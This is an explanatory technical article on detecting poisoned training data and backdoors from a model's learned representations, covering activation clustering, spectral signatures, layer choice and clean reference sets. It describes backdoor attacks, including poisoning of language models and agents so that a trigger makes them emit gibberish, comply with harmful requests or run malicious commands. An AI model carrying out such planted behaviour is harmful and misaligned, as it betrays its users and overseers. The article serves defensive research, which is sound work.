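# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training data from a model's learned representations

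## What poisoning and backdoors are, and why detectors look inside the model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training samples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, phrase or other feature the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. Developers collect training data from the web, contractors and volunteers, and cannot inspect all of it by hand. One family of defences therefore detects poisoned samples mainly by examining what a model computes from each sample, rather than the sample itself.

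The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs, labelled them as speed-limit signs and put them in the training set of a traffic-sign detector. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

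In the field's vocabulary, the stop sign is the source class, from which the attacker takes samples to alter. The speed limit is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The attack success rate, here 90.3%, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

The poison rate is the poisoned share of either the whole training set or the target class, and a figure for it means little unless one knows which. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. An attacker who poisons 250 of them, all with one label, has poisoned 5% of the target class and 0.5% of the whole set. The two rates can differ much more. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 poisoned pictures among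 some 600,000 to make a face-recognition model identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a chosen person. Those pictures were less than 0.01% of the whole set, but the set covered 1,283 people, so 50 pictures equal roughly a tenth of an average person's class.

Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the test images carry no trigger. In the road-sign experiment, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy on the speed-limit class fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but only someone who could compare the model with one trained without the backdoor would have noticed.

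*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two older attacks. Conventional poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy in general, so the damage shows up in the first test. In an adversarial example, the attacker computes a small change to one particular input that fools a model whose training was not tampered with. A backdoor trigger works on many inputs, and the attacker can choose whatever trigger is most convenient.

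Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the entire training process. Detectors of poisoned data are usually designed against a weaker attacker, who can change some samples and their labels but takes no part in the training.

### The main kinds of attack

Attacks differ chiefly in what the trigger looks like and in what happens to the labels.

- A fixed-patch attack stamps the same small pattern on every poisoned sample. The yellow sticker is one, and researchers often call the whole type BadNets.
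- A blended attack mixes a faint second image into the entire picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues defined the result as a weighted average of picture and pattern, and one of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon.
- A clean-label attack leaves a correct-looking label on every altered sample, so the attacker would put stickers only on genuine speed-limit signs. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) is an early example. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat"; adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat".
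- A source-specific attack plants a trigger that works only on chosen source classes. The sticker would turn a stop sign into a speed limit and leave a yield sign alone.
- A sample-specific attack gives each input a trigger of its own, so the poisoned samples share no fixed pattern.
- A warping attack adds nothing to the picture and bends its geometry slightly.
- Targeted poisoning without a trigger aims at one particular input, which the attacker later presents as it is. Chen, Liu and colleagues came close to this with an attack keyed to a single photograph, allowing for a little noise. It took five poisoned samples in the same set of 600,000.

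Text models can be attacked in the same way. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, added the nonsense signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The resulting model classified positive reviews as negative whenever the signature appeared at the end.

### Raw inputs against representations

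A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output is the input's representation at that layer, also called its activation vector or embedding. A classifier F can be written as F(x) = l(f(x)), where f covers everything up to the last layer and l is the final step that turns f(x) into a label. Detectors most often use f(x), or something close to it, as the representation.

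The alternative is to look for odd samples among the images themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They inverted a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, they took all the samples that shared a label, compressed each to ten numbers and split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers points around a fixed number of centres. They did this once with the pixels and once with the activations of the last hidden layer.

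Detection using activations reached 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 58.6% and 15.8% using pixels. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that are flagged. The pixel accuracy was below the 90% that a detector would have scored by flagging nothing. For three of the ten digits, the F1 score on pixels was below 0.3%.

Pixels do hold some information about poisoning. When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned a third of each class, the same clustering of raw images reached 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%. At the low poison rates an attacker would choose, the ordinary variety of handwriting may hide the difference, so the poison may show up in the pixels only when it makes up a large part of the class.

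Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, got the same result on CIFAR-10 with another method. They took 5,000 clean images of one class, added 500 poisoned ones and looked for the direction in which the data varied most. Along that direction, the poisoned and clean samples overlapped in the raw images but were clearly separated in the model's representations.

Two groups separate in this way only if the distance between their averages is large compared with the spread within each group. Photographs of birds vary greatly, and a trigger as small as a single pixel barely changes their average. Training often flips and shifts images at random, which moves the trigger, so Tran and colleagues also ran the test without these changes. The signal in the raw images was still too weak to detect.

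Learned representations do not guarantee detection, because the score computed from them also matters. Tran and colleagues found that scoring images by the length of their representation vectors left substantial overlap between poisoned and clean images. Both teams' results show that training a network makes poisoned data much easier to separate from clean data. But each team ran only its own method on the raw data, so another method might do better there.

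### Why poisoned samples stand apart

The pattern behind these results is called latent separability. It is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinguishable groups in representation space, while an unpoisoned class forms only one. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) plotted the representations for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, found two visible clusters each time, and discussed two explanations.

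One explanation is that the trigger's signal outweighs all others. A stickered stop sign is still red, octagonal and marked STOP, and a network trained to label it a speed limit has to override those features. It learns a very strong response to the sticker, and since only the poisoned samples contain the sticker, this response separates them from the rest of the class. Tran and colleagues reasoned similarly that training should amplify the trigger because it predicts the label on its own. Gu and colleagues had already found something similar in their traffic-sign models, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active if and only if the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the layer's other neurons.

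The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. It can fit the poisoned samples from the sticker alone, a task nearly unrelated to telling real signs apart. Nothing in training then makes the network represent a stickered stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign alike, although both get the same label.

Qi and colleagues call the two views heuristic and complementary, which seems right because there is not yet enough evidence to choose between them. They then designed attacks that counteract both mechanisms at once, and the separation shrank. This result gives both views some indirect support and shows that separation can be avoided.

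Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave another reason why mislabelled poison should separate from the clean samples that share its label. A poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed limit still resembles a stop sign, and the model must distinguish real stop signs from real speed limits, so the poisoned sample's activations should lie near those of its source class. Their plots of MNIST activations show this. This reason does not apply to clean-label attacks, because the altered samples come from the target class to begin with.

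Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. A hat in a photo of a cat might be an attacker's trigger or an ordinary part of the picture. Some features even act as triggers when nobody has planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make a model trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, answer "tennis ball", and adding deer antlers can make a model trained on CIFAR-10 answer "deer". Every defence must therefore assume something, whether about the trigger's size, its effect on accuracy, the structure of the clean data or, as here, the shape of the representations. A detector that relies on latent separability will miss attacks that leave no separate group, and it may flag a rare but innocent group that is separate.

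### The common procedure

Most representation-based defences follow the same five steps.

1. Train a model on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through that model and record its representation at a chosen layer, usually sorting the samples by label.
3. Score the samples, or groups of samples, for how suspicious they look. Activation clustering splits each class in two and judges the halves; spectral signatures score each sample along the direction of greatest variation.
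4. Remove the samples that fall on the wrong side of a threshold.
5. Train a new model on what remains.

In the first step, the defender deliberately produces a backdoored model, because the backdoor makes the poison visible. If the poison does not create a backdoor, both explanations of separation give little reason to expect the poisoned examples to form a separate group. This happened on a second set of traffic signs, where Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned.

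For the last step, the defender can also restore the flagged samples' source labels and continue training the same model, which takes less training than discarding them and starting over. On MNIST, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues needed 14 passes over the relabeled samples, compared with 80 passes over the full data when training from scratch. Tran and colleagues removed the flagged samples and retrained from scratch. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the misclassification rate for triggered images fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained only on clean data.

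### Three different jobs

"Backdoor detection" covers three tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for another. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort the tasks by the stage at which they occur and by what the defender has access to.

The earliest task is finding poisoned training samples. The defender has the training set and wants to separate the suspicious samples from the clean ones. In the running example, this means picking out the stickered stop signs among the images labeled as speed limits. The five steps above are for this task. The defender can compare thousands of samples with the same label, and a mistake removes a few good images or leaves a few bad ones in.

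Defenders flag triggered inputs while the model is in use. For example, when a car's camera delivers a single picture, the defender must decide at once whether it carries a trigger. The defender has no trusted label to check the picture against, and perhaps no other triggered input to compare it with.

A defender who has only a finished model and, at best, a small set of clean samples has to decide whether the model as a whole is backdoored. Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in this position, because the publisher keeps the training data, including any poisoned data.

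### Small numbers of poisoned samples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that the percentage of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure of the danger. Researchers had long used that measure, and it made large language models seem hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a training corpus is a huge amount of text for an outsider to plant. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens, or word pieces. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

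Poisoning the training data with 250 documents implanted the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-parameter model the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success was judged by how much perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 marks noticeable degradation, and in the successful runs the rise exceeded 200. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned samples remained about as effective.

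Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed varies a good deal with the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for fine-tuning in a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer. Over 161 fine-tuning runs, they found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data.

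Planting such a command through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, seems harder still. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on a 100-billion-token corpus that was 0.1% poisoned, then put it through the later stages of training with clean data. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. With the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. A few hundred documents are therefore enough for a crude backdoor when measured straight after pretraining, but there is no good evidence yet that they are enough for a reliable one in a finished agent.

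Even so, these counts make detection difficult. Most image detectors work class by class, and the 50 face pictures of 2017, though a tiny part of the whole set, were a visible minority of one class. A pretraining corpus has no classes to concentrate the poison. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, 0.00016% means one poisoned document in roughly 600,000, and a detector that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would discard about 600 clean ones for each poisoned one it caught. A detector that misses some of the poisoned documents can also leave enough for the attack to work. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used and a filter removes 70% of them, the remaining 300 still exceed the 250 that sufficed.

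## Choosing the model, the layer and the reference data

The number of poisoned samples a detector misses depends partly on choices the defender makes before computing any score. The defender must choose a model to supply the representations, a layer to read them from and a way to group the samples. The training settings also matter, as does whether the defender relies on a set of trusted samples.

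### Whose representations to use

One can either train a model on the suspect data or use an independent encoder, a network already trained on other data and used to turn each sample into a vector without further training.

Poisoned examples are harder to find with a model trained on the suspect data if that model has only partly learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues ran their spectral method 18 times on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images in one class, varying the trigger and the classes. In the twelve runs where the backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered test images, the method missed at most one poisoned image. In the six runs where the backdoor worked on fewer than 90%, the method missed between 1 and 57. It missed the most with the weakest backdoor, which was still dangerous because it worked 74% of the time.

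An independent encoder needs less computation. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, needed 5,411 seconds on one graphics card to train a CIFAR-10 model on contaminated data, whereas a ready-made encoder only has to process each image once. But it was not trained to connect the trigger with a label, so a small sticker is unlikely to have much effect on its representations. It can still reveal a mismatch between a picture and its label, since a stop sign labelled as a speed limit stands out from real speed limit signs with or without the sticker. Ordinary labelling mistakes stand out in the same way. A clean-label attack produces no such mismatch, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled, as when a picture of a cat wearing a hat is labelled "cat". A downloaded encoder may also contain a backdoor.

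Tran and colleagues mention an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, as a possible source of representations. But they tested classifiers trained on poisoned data, so their results do not support using an encoder trained on data without the trigger. Defenders of code models also have to choose an encoder, such as CodeBERT or CodeT5, and some filters for language-model data use ready-made sentence embeddings.

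### Which layer to read

Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers to features closer to the final label. Both of the 2018 detection papers used late layers. Chen and colleagues, who introduced activation clustering, used the last hidden layer and found that adding earlier layers lowered detection on MNIST. They suggest that low-level features carry little information about poisoning and mostly add noise. Tran and colleagues used a network built from blocks called residual units and took representations from the second-to-last unit. Their method worked on many of the later layers, but this one removed the most poisoned images on average.

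Later studies disagree about how much the layer matters. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares two layers for detecting triggered inputs. With three trigger patterns and one source class, the detector caught 98.1% to 99.2% of triggered images using the last hidden layer and 99.8% using the second-to-last convolutional layer. The false positive rate rose from zero to at most 1.3%. The layer mattered more for identifying which class a triggered image came from, with accuracy of 77% to 86% using the last hidden layer and 60% to 85% using the convolutional layer.

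*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) compares poisoned and clean samples from the target class and finds that they differ most at one "critical layer". This layer is at or near the one that contributes most to assigning clean samples to their true class, so a defender can locate it with a few clean samples and no knowledge of the trigger.

The best layer may also depend on the attack. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and plotted 2,000 samples at several depths of the network. One test used an all-to-all attack, which labels each poisoned image as the next class instead of giving them all one target label. With a fixed patch as the trigger, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones at layers 6 and 10 but less so in deeper layers. With a warping trigger, they hardly separated at most layers.

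This seems to conflict with the MNIST result, where Chen and colleagues also used an all-to-all attack and got nearly perfect detection from the last hidden layer. The datasets and networks differ, and the way the images were grouped may also explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues examined one class at a time, while the plots by Hou and colleagues show all ten classes together. In deep layers, images cluster by class, which can hide a split within each class.

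Hou and colleagues combine features from multiple layers instead of choosing one. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of values, and their method takes from each grid the value that is least probable given the filter's usual mean and spread. It joins these values from all hidden layers into one vector per image. Because the deepest features separate the natural classes, the method then drops the last layers one at a time until the clean images form a single cluster. The defender no longer has to guess the right layer, but has to repeat the clustering at each step and set a threshold for when the cluster is stable enough.

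### Which samples to compare

Most detectors compare samples that share a label, which can be either the label given in the dataset or the one the model predicts. Tran and colleagues group samples by given label, while Chen and colleagues, in their pseudocode, group them by predicted label.

Grouping samples by given label and grouping them by prediction produce nearly the same groups if the model fits its training data almost perfectly. The groups differ for samples the model has failed to learn. Suppose a stop sign with a sticker is falsely labeled as a speed limit, but the model still classifies it as a stop sign. Grouping by prediction puts the picture among genuine stop signs, where it looks ordinary, while grouping by given label leaves it among the speed limit signs. The given label therefore seems safer for training data, though neither team compared the two. An input that arrives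 while the model is in use has no given label, so it can only be grouped by prediction.

Natural subgroups can cause detection errors under either grouping. Activation clustering always divides a class in two, poisoned or not, and when Chen and colleagues ran it on clean digits, the 4s split 70/30. A detector could mistake a clean subgroup for the poison, or it could split the class by natural subgroup and leave poison in both halves.

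Both teams tested this by merging classes. Chen and colleagues combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, then poisoned it with altered 6s in one experiment and with altered 4s, 5s and 6s in another. They also used the merged digits to poison the class of zeros. In all these tests, accuracy was at least 99.9% and the F1 score was at least 99.6%. On road signs, they poisoned the warning class, which ranges from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with both stop signs and speed limits, and the clustering separated the poison perfectly.

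Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets". When they added poisoned cars labelled as pets, their method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In eight runs with poisoned pets labelled as cars, it left between zero and six poisoned images in each run. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% in every run.

According to Chen and colleagues, the result occurs because a network trained with 7s and 8s under one label doesn't have to tell them apart, but still has to tell both from 6s. In their plots, the merged digits were poorly separated from one another.

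However, the merged subgroups were all large, and neither team tested a rare subgroup about as small as the poisoned set, which would be easier to mistake for poison. The explanation also applies only to a model trained with the merged labels. An independent encoder that has learned to distinguish cats from dogs would presumably still represent them differently, so splitting "pets" into two clusters might separate cats from dogs instead of poisoned examples from clean ones.

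### How training changes the separation

Data augmentation, which randomly flips, shifts or turns images during training, can stop a backdoor from forming. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used rotation as the trigger on images of German traffic signs. With 1% of the whole training set poisoned, signs turned by 30 degrees fooled the model 79.5% of the time. When training included random rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the rate fell to 1.0%.

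This protects the model but leaves a detector with hardly any backdoor to find. The poisoned images remain in the dataset, so a model later trained on it without rotations may still learn the backdoor. It therefore seems sensible to train the detection model with no more augmentation than the final model will have. This is an inference, because Wu and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation on the attack, not on the separation.

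The number of epochs, or passes over the training data, matters for a similar reason. Hou and colleagues tracked two attacks through the first ten epochs. Both quickly approached full success when they had a single target class. In the all-to-all and random-false-label versions, attack success stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images. A defender who examines the representations too early may do so before the model has learned the backdoor.

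Even the network's random starting values can affect whether detection works. Wu and colleagues repeated some of their experiments, changing only the random seed. On traffic signs, with only 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned, activation clustering removed more than 98% of the poison in four runs and none in the fifth. On a set of face pictures, with only 0.1% poisoned (about ten pictures), spectral signatures found no poison in three runs out of five. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Training several models would help, but it multiplies the computation, and removing everything that any of them flags would discard more clean samples.

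Label smoothing is an attempt to sharpen the separation deliberately. Normally the training target y gives all its weight to the labelled class. Smoothing replaces it with (1 − α)y + α/K, where K is the number of classes and α the smoothing rate. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, prove that this is the same as adding a penalty to the usual training loss. For a sample with label y, the penalty is

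(α/K) Σₖ (W_y − Wₖ) · f(x),

where f(x) is the last hidden representation and Wₖ holds the final layer's weights for class k. The penalty pushes all samples with one label in the same direction, which makes each class more compact. With a uniform α, it pushes clean and poisoned samples of that class equally.

Peng and colleagues therefore give each sample its own smoothing rate. During the first epochs (ten on CIFAR-10), they record each sample's margin, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. They convert each sample's average margin into a rate between 0 and 0.2, with the highest rates for the samples the model learns most easily, and then continue training. The model tends to learn poisoned samples with false labels slowly, so these samples get lower rates and end up apart from the rest of the class.

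Their hardest tests used attacks that Qi and colleagues had designed to reduce latent separability. Against one of these attacks, with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (0.3% of the whole set), spectral signatures removed 0.7% of the poison after ordinary training, 33.3% with uniform smoothing and 72.7% with individual rates. SPECTRE, a later, related method, removed 2.6%, 66.7% and 82.0%. Activation clustering never removed more than 3.3%.

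Uniform smoothing can also weaken a defense. Against a clean-label attack triggered by a wave pattern, SPECTRE alone cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, but with uniform smoothing the success rate was 73.3%. Using individual smoothing rates brought it back to 0.5%.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class into two halves and smoothed one at 0.1 and the other at 0.7. The classes they plotted split into two visible groups, although the halves differed only in smoothing rate. Individual smoothing therefore separates samples by how easily the model learns them, so a clean image that is hard to learn may be grouped with the poisoned ones. They report accuracy on clean images rather than false positive rates. In the test with 150 poisoned images, accuracy was 93.8% with no defence, 90.3% after SPECTRE alone and 88.6% after SPECTRE with individual smoothing.

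### What a clean reference set adds

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and the method of Hou and colleagues work without trusted data. Defenders can still benefit from a clean reference set, a small collection of samples they trust to be unpoisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest using one to learn what score a clean class normally gets. The layer-wise study uses one to find the critical layer and compares new samples with it.

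The reference set does not need to be large. Some early defences assumed between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted MNIST images, according to Chen and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues later reported in the Meta-Sift paper that most existing defences needed fewer than 1,000 samples, often less than 1% of the training data. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) presents a method that requires access only to a model's outputs and assumes about 30 samples or fewer.

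The purity of the reference data matters far more. A detector that examines the frequency content of images caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when Zeng and colleagues gave it 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A method for repairing backdoored models left an attack success rate of 12.6% when its 1,000 reference images were all clean and 81.8% when eight were poisoned. Neither method scores training samples by their representations, so detectors that do might tolerate contamination better or worse.

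Drawing the reference set at random from the suspect data is risky. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 100 random samples have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one poisoned sample.

Human inspection does not reliably remove poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional data labellers to check sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned. When the attack had changed both the picture and the label, the labellers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images, so about 1.3% of the images they accepted would still be poisoned. When the attack had changed only the picture and left the label correct, they missed over 86%, little better than guessing. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones.

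Choosing the least suspicious samples by an existing score did not solve the problem either. Zeng and colleagues selected the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest spectral scores. Compared with a random selection, theirs contained 72% as much poison for a fixed-patch attack and 167% as much for one clean-label attack.

Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. This split should put the poisoned samples in the second part, because a model trained on clean data has not learned the trigger or the false labels. Trying every split is impossible, so a small network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, which the method adjusts during training. Meta-Sift repeats this with several models, shows each one randomly altered copies of the images, and keeps the samples with the highest average weight.

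The resulting 1,000 images contained no poison in any of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks tested. With such a set, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of fixed-patch poison, compared with 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a random one. Precision declines as the set grows, but on traffic signs it stayed high up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, for an attack that left labels unchanged. The method also assumes that most of the data is clean. The main tests poisoned at least a tenth of the target class, so much smaller amounts may be harder to exclude.

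The table gives a starting point for each choice.

| Choice | Starting point | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Train on the suspect data until the model fits it | Use an independent encoder to find false labels cheaply, but do not rely on it against clean-label attacks |
| Layer | Last hidden layer | Try earlier or combined layers if the poison may have many target labels |
| Grouping | Given label | Use the predicted label for inputs that arrive while the model is in use |
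| Training | No more augmentation than in the final model, and several random seeds | Add individual label smoothing if the attacker may have reduced the separation |
| Reference set | None, if the detector can do without | Use a small set from a trusted source, or sift one from the data if no such source exists |

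## Splitting each class into groups: activation clustering and its successors

Once a defender has chosen a model, a layer and a way of grouping the samples, each class is a set of vectors. If latent separability holds, a poisoned class should split into two clusters, one clean and one poisoned. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides every class into two clusters and then checks whether either is poisoned. Several later detectors follow the same two steps but change how they divide the class or check the result.

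### The procedure

The method takes the last hidden layer's output for every training sample and treats each class separately.

Each vector may hold hundreds of numbers or more, and distances are less informative in so many dimensions because near and far points end up almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues therefore compress the vectors with independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data vary independently of one another. They kept ten components, but six or fourteen worked about as well. ICA gave better results than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

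They then run k-means with two centres. The algorithm assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the sum of the squared distances between the samples and their centres. They also tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy. In their experiments, k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean ones.

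Since clean classes are split in two as well, the defender still needs a rule for deciding what the clusters mean.

### Three ways to judge the clusters

Chen and colleagues proposed three rules and compared them on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. Seven came from the MNIST digits, two from road signs and one from film reviews.

The rule that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a class with 15% poison splits 85/15. A defender who assumes an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class can flag any cluster smaller than that share. But some clean classes split as unevenly as 70/30, and the class of warning signs, with 30% of its samples poisoned, split 71/29. The rule therefore works only if the poisoned share of a class is clearly smaller than the share in a clean class's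 smaller cluster.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each sample, a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its samples. A value near 1 means the two clusters are compact and far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. The team suggested flagging classes that score above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

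Even on the paper's own data, no threshold in that range separated all the poisoned classes from the clean ones. A threshold of 0.15 would have missed three of the ten poisoned classes, and a threshold of 0.10 would have flagged three of the ten clean ones. The class of traffic warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

The thresholds did much worse on other data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, tested them on 20 classes of ImageNet photographs and 43 classes of German traffic signs, with three kinds of attack. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.10 caught about half of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged almost 40% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.15 caught 3% of the poisoned classes and flagged 19% of the clean ones, so a flagged class was less likely than average to be poisoned. Clean and poisoned classes scored in the same range. A defender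 using this rule therefore needs a clean reference set to calibrate the threshold.

The rule that needs the most computation is exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a suspicious cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. The new model should classify genuine speed-limit signs mostly as speed limits, and stop signs with stickers as stop signs, because it has never seen the sticker paired with the wrong label. The score is l/p, where l is the number of removed samples that the new model assigns to their given label and p is the number it assigns to the most common other label. The team recommends treating a cluster as poisoned if its score is below 1.

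This rule separated all ten pairs, with poisoned clusters scoring at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. It also identifies the class the poison came from, which helps with the repair. But it requires at least one extra round of training, and more if the defender tests the suspicious clusters one at a time. It should also fail against clean-label attacks, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A new model would classify a removed picture of a cat in a hat as a cat, which matches the given label, so the cluster would score as clean.

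| Rule | Poisoned classes | Clean classes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% of the class | 30% to 47% | Fails if a clean class splits unevenly or the poison is plentiful |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 | The ranges overlap, and thresholds do not carry over to other data |
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 316 | Needs retraining and relies on wrong labels |

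It helps to check which rule ready-made software applies. One library's documentation page, *training filtering*, lists an option that simply selects the smallest cluster. Applied to every class, this option would discard 30% to 47% of each clean class, judging by the splits Chen and colleagues measured.

People can also inspect the clusters. For images, Chen and colleagues made a mosaic and an average of the pictures in each cluster, and the mosaic of one "speed limit" cluster clearly showed stop signs with stickers. For text, they extracted each cluster's main topics. In the negative class of film reviews, the leading word for a cluster of 479 reviews was the attacker's signature, and the other words included "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. A person needs to look at each cluster only once, but would see little amiss if the trigger were nearly invisible and the images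 were correctly labelled.

### Results and repair

Apart from MNIST, the main tests used the film reviews and LISA, a collection of road signs cut from video filmed by a moving car. Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean samples perfectly on LISA, at both 15% and 33% poison, and on the reviews, where 10% of the negative class was poison. These conditions were favourable because every attack used a fixed trigger and false labels, and the poison always made up at least a tenth of the class.

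The team tested relabelling as a repair on an MNIST model trained with 33% poison. On test data that included triggered digits, it cut the model's error from between 31% and 35% for every digit to at most 1.6%. Relabelling may work well because it gives the network direct counterexamples, such as a stickered stop sign relabelled "stop". But the defender must know the source class to relabel the data, and a clean-label attack leaves no false label to correct.

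### Why small amounts of poison get lost

K-means favours the split that most reduces squared error, whatever causes it. It can therefore divide a class along ordinary variation instead of separating out a small group of poisoned samples, even when that group is clearly distinct.

Suppose that a class spreads out like a bell curve along its widest direction, with standard deviation s. Cutting it in half there reduces the squared error by (2/π)s², or about 0.64s², per sample. Suppose also that a share e of the class is poison, and that the poisoned samples sit close together at distance D from the centre of the clean ones, at right angles to the widest direction. Separating them from the rest reduces the squared error by e(1 − e)D² per sample. The poison split therefore wins only if

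D > 0.8s / √(e(1 − e)).

D has to exceed about 1.7s at a poison share of 33%, 2.7s at 10%, 4.7s at 3%, and about 8s at 1%. Rare poison contributes so little to the total k-means error that isolating it reduces the error only slightly, unless the poison is very far away.

The calculation is only an illustration. A tight group of poison also makes the class a little narrower along its widest direction, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower, mainly when the poison share is high. ICA normally rescales its components to equal variance, so the spread along the widest direction is no longer the right measure, but the factor e(1 − e) still makes small groups harder to separate. *K-means clustering versus validation measures* reports that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, regardless of the true sizes.

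When clustering divides a class by natural variation rather than separating poisoned from clean examples, all three rules fail. The two halves are similar in size and poorly separated, and a model retrained without one half assigns most of that half to its given label. The class therefore looks clean, and the poison remains in one half or is scattered over both.

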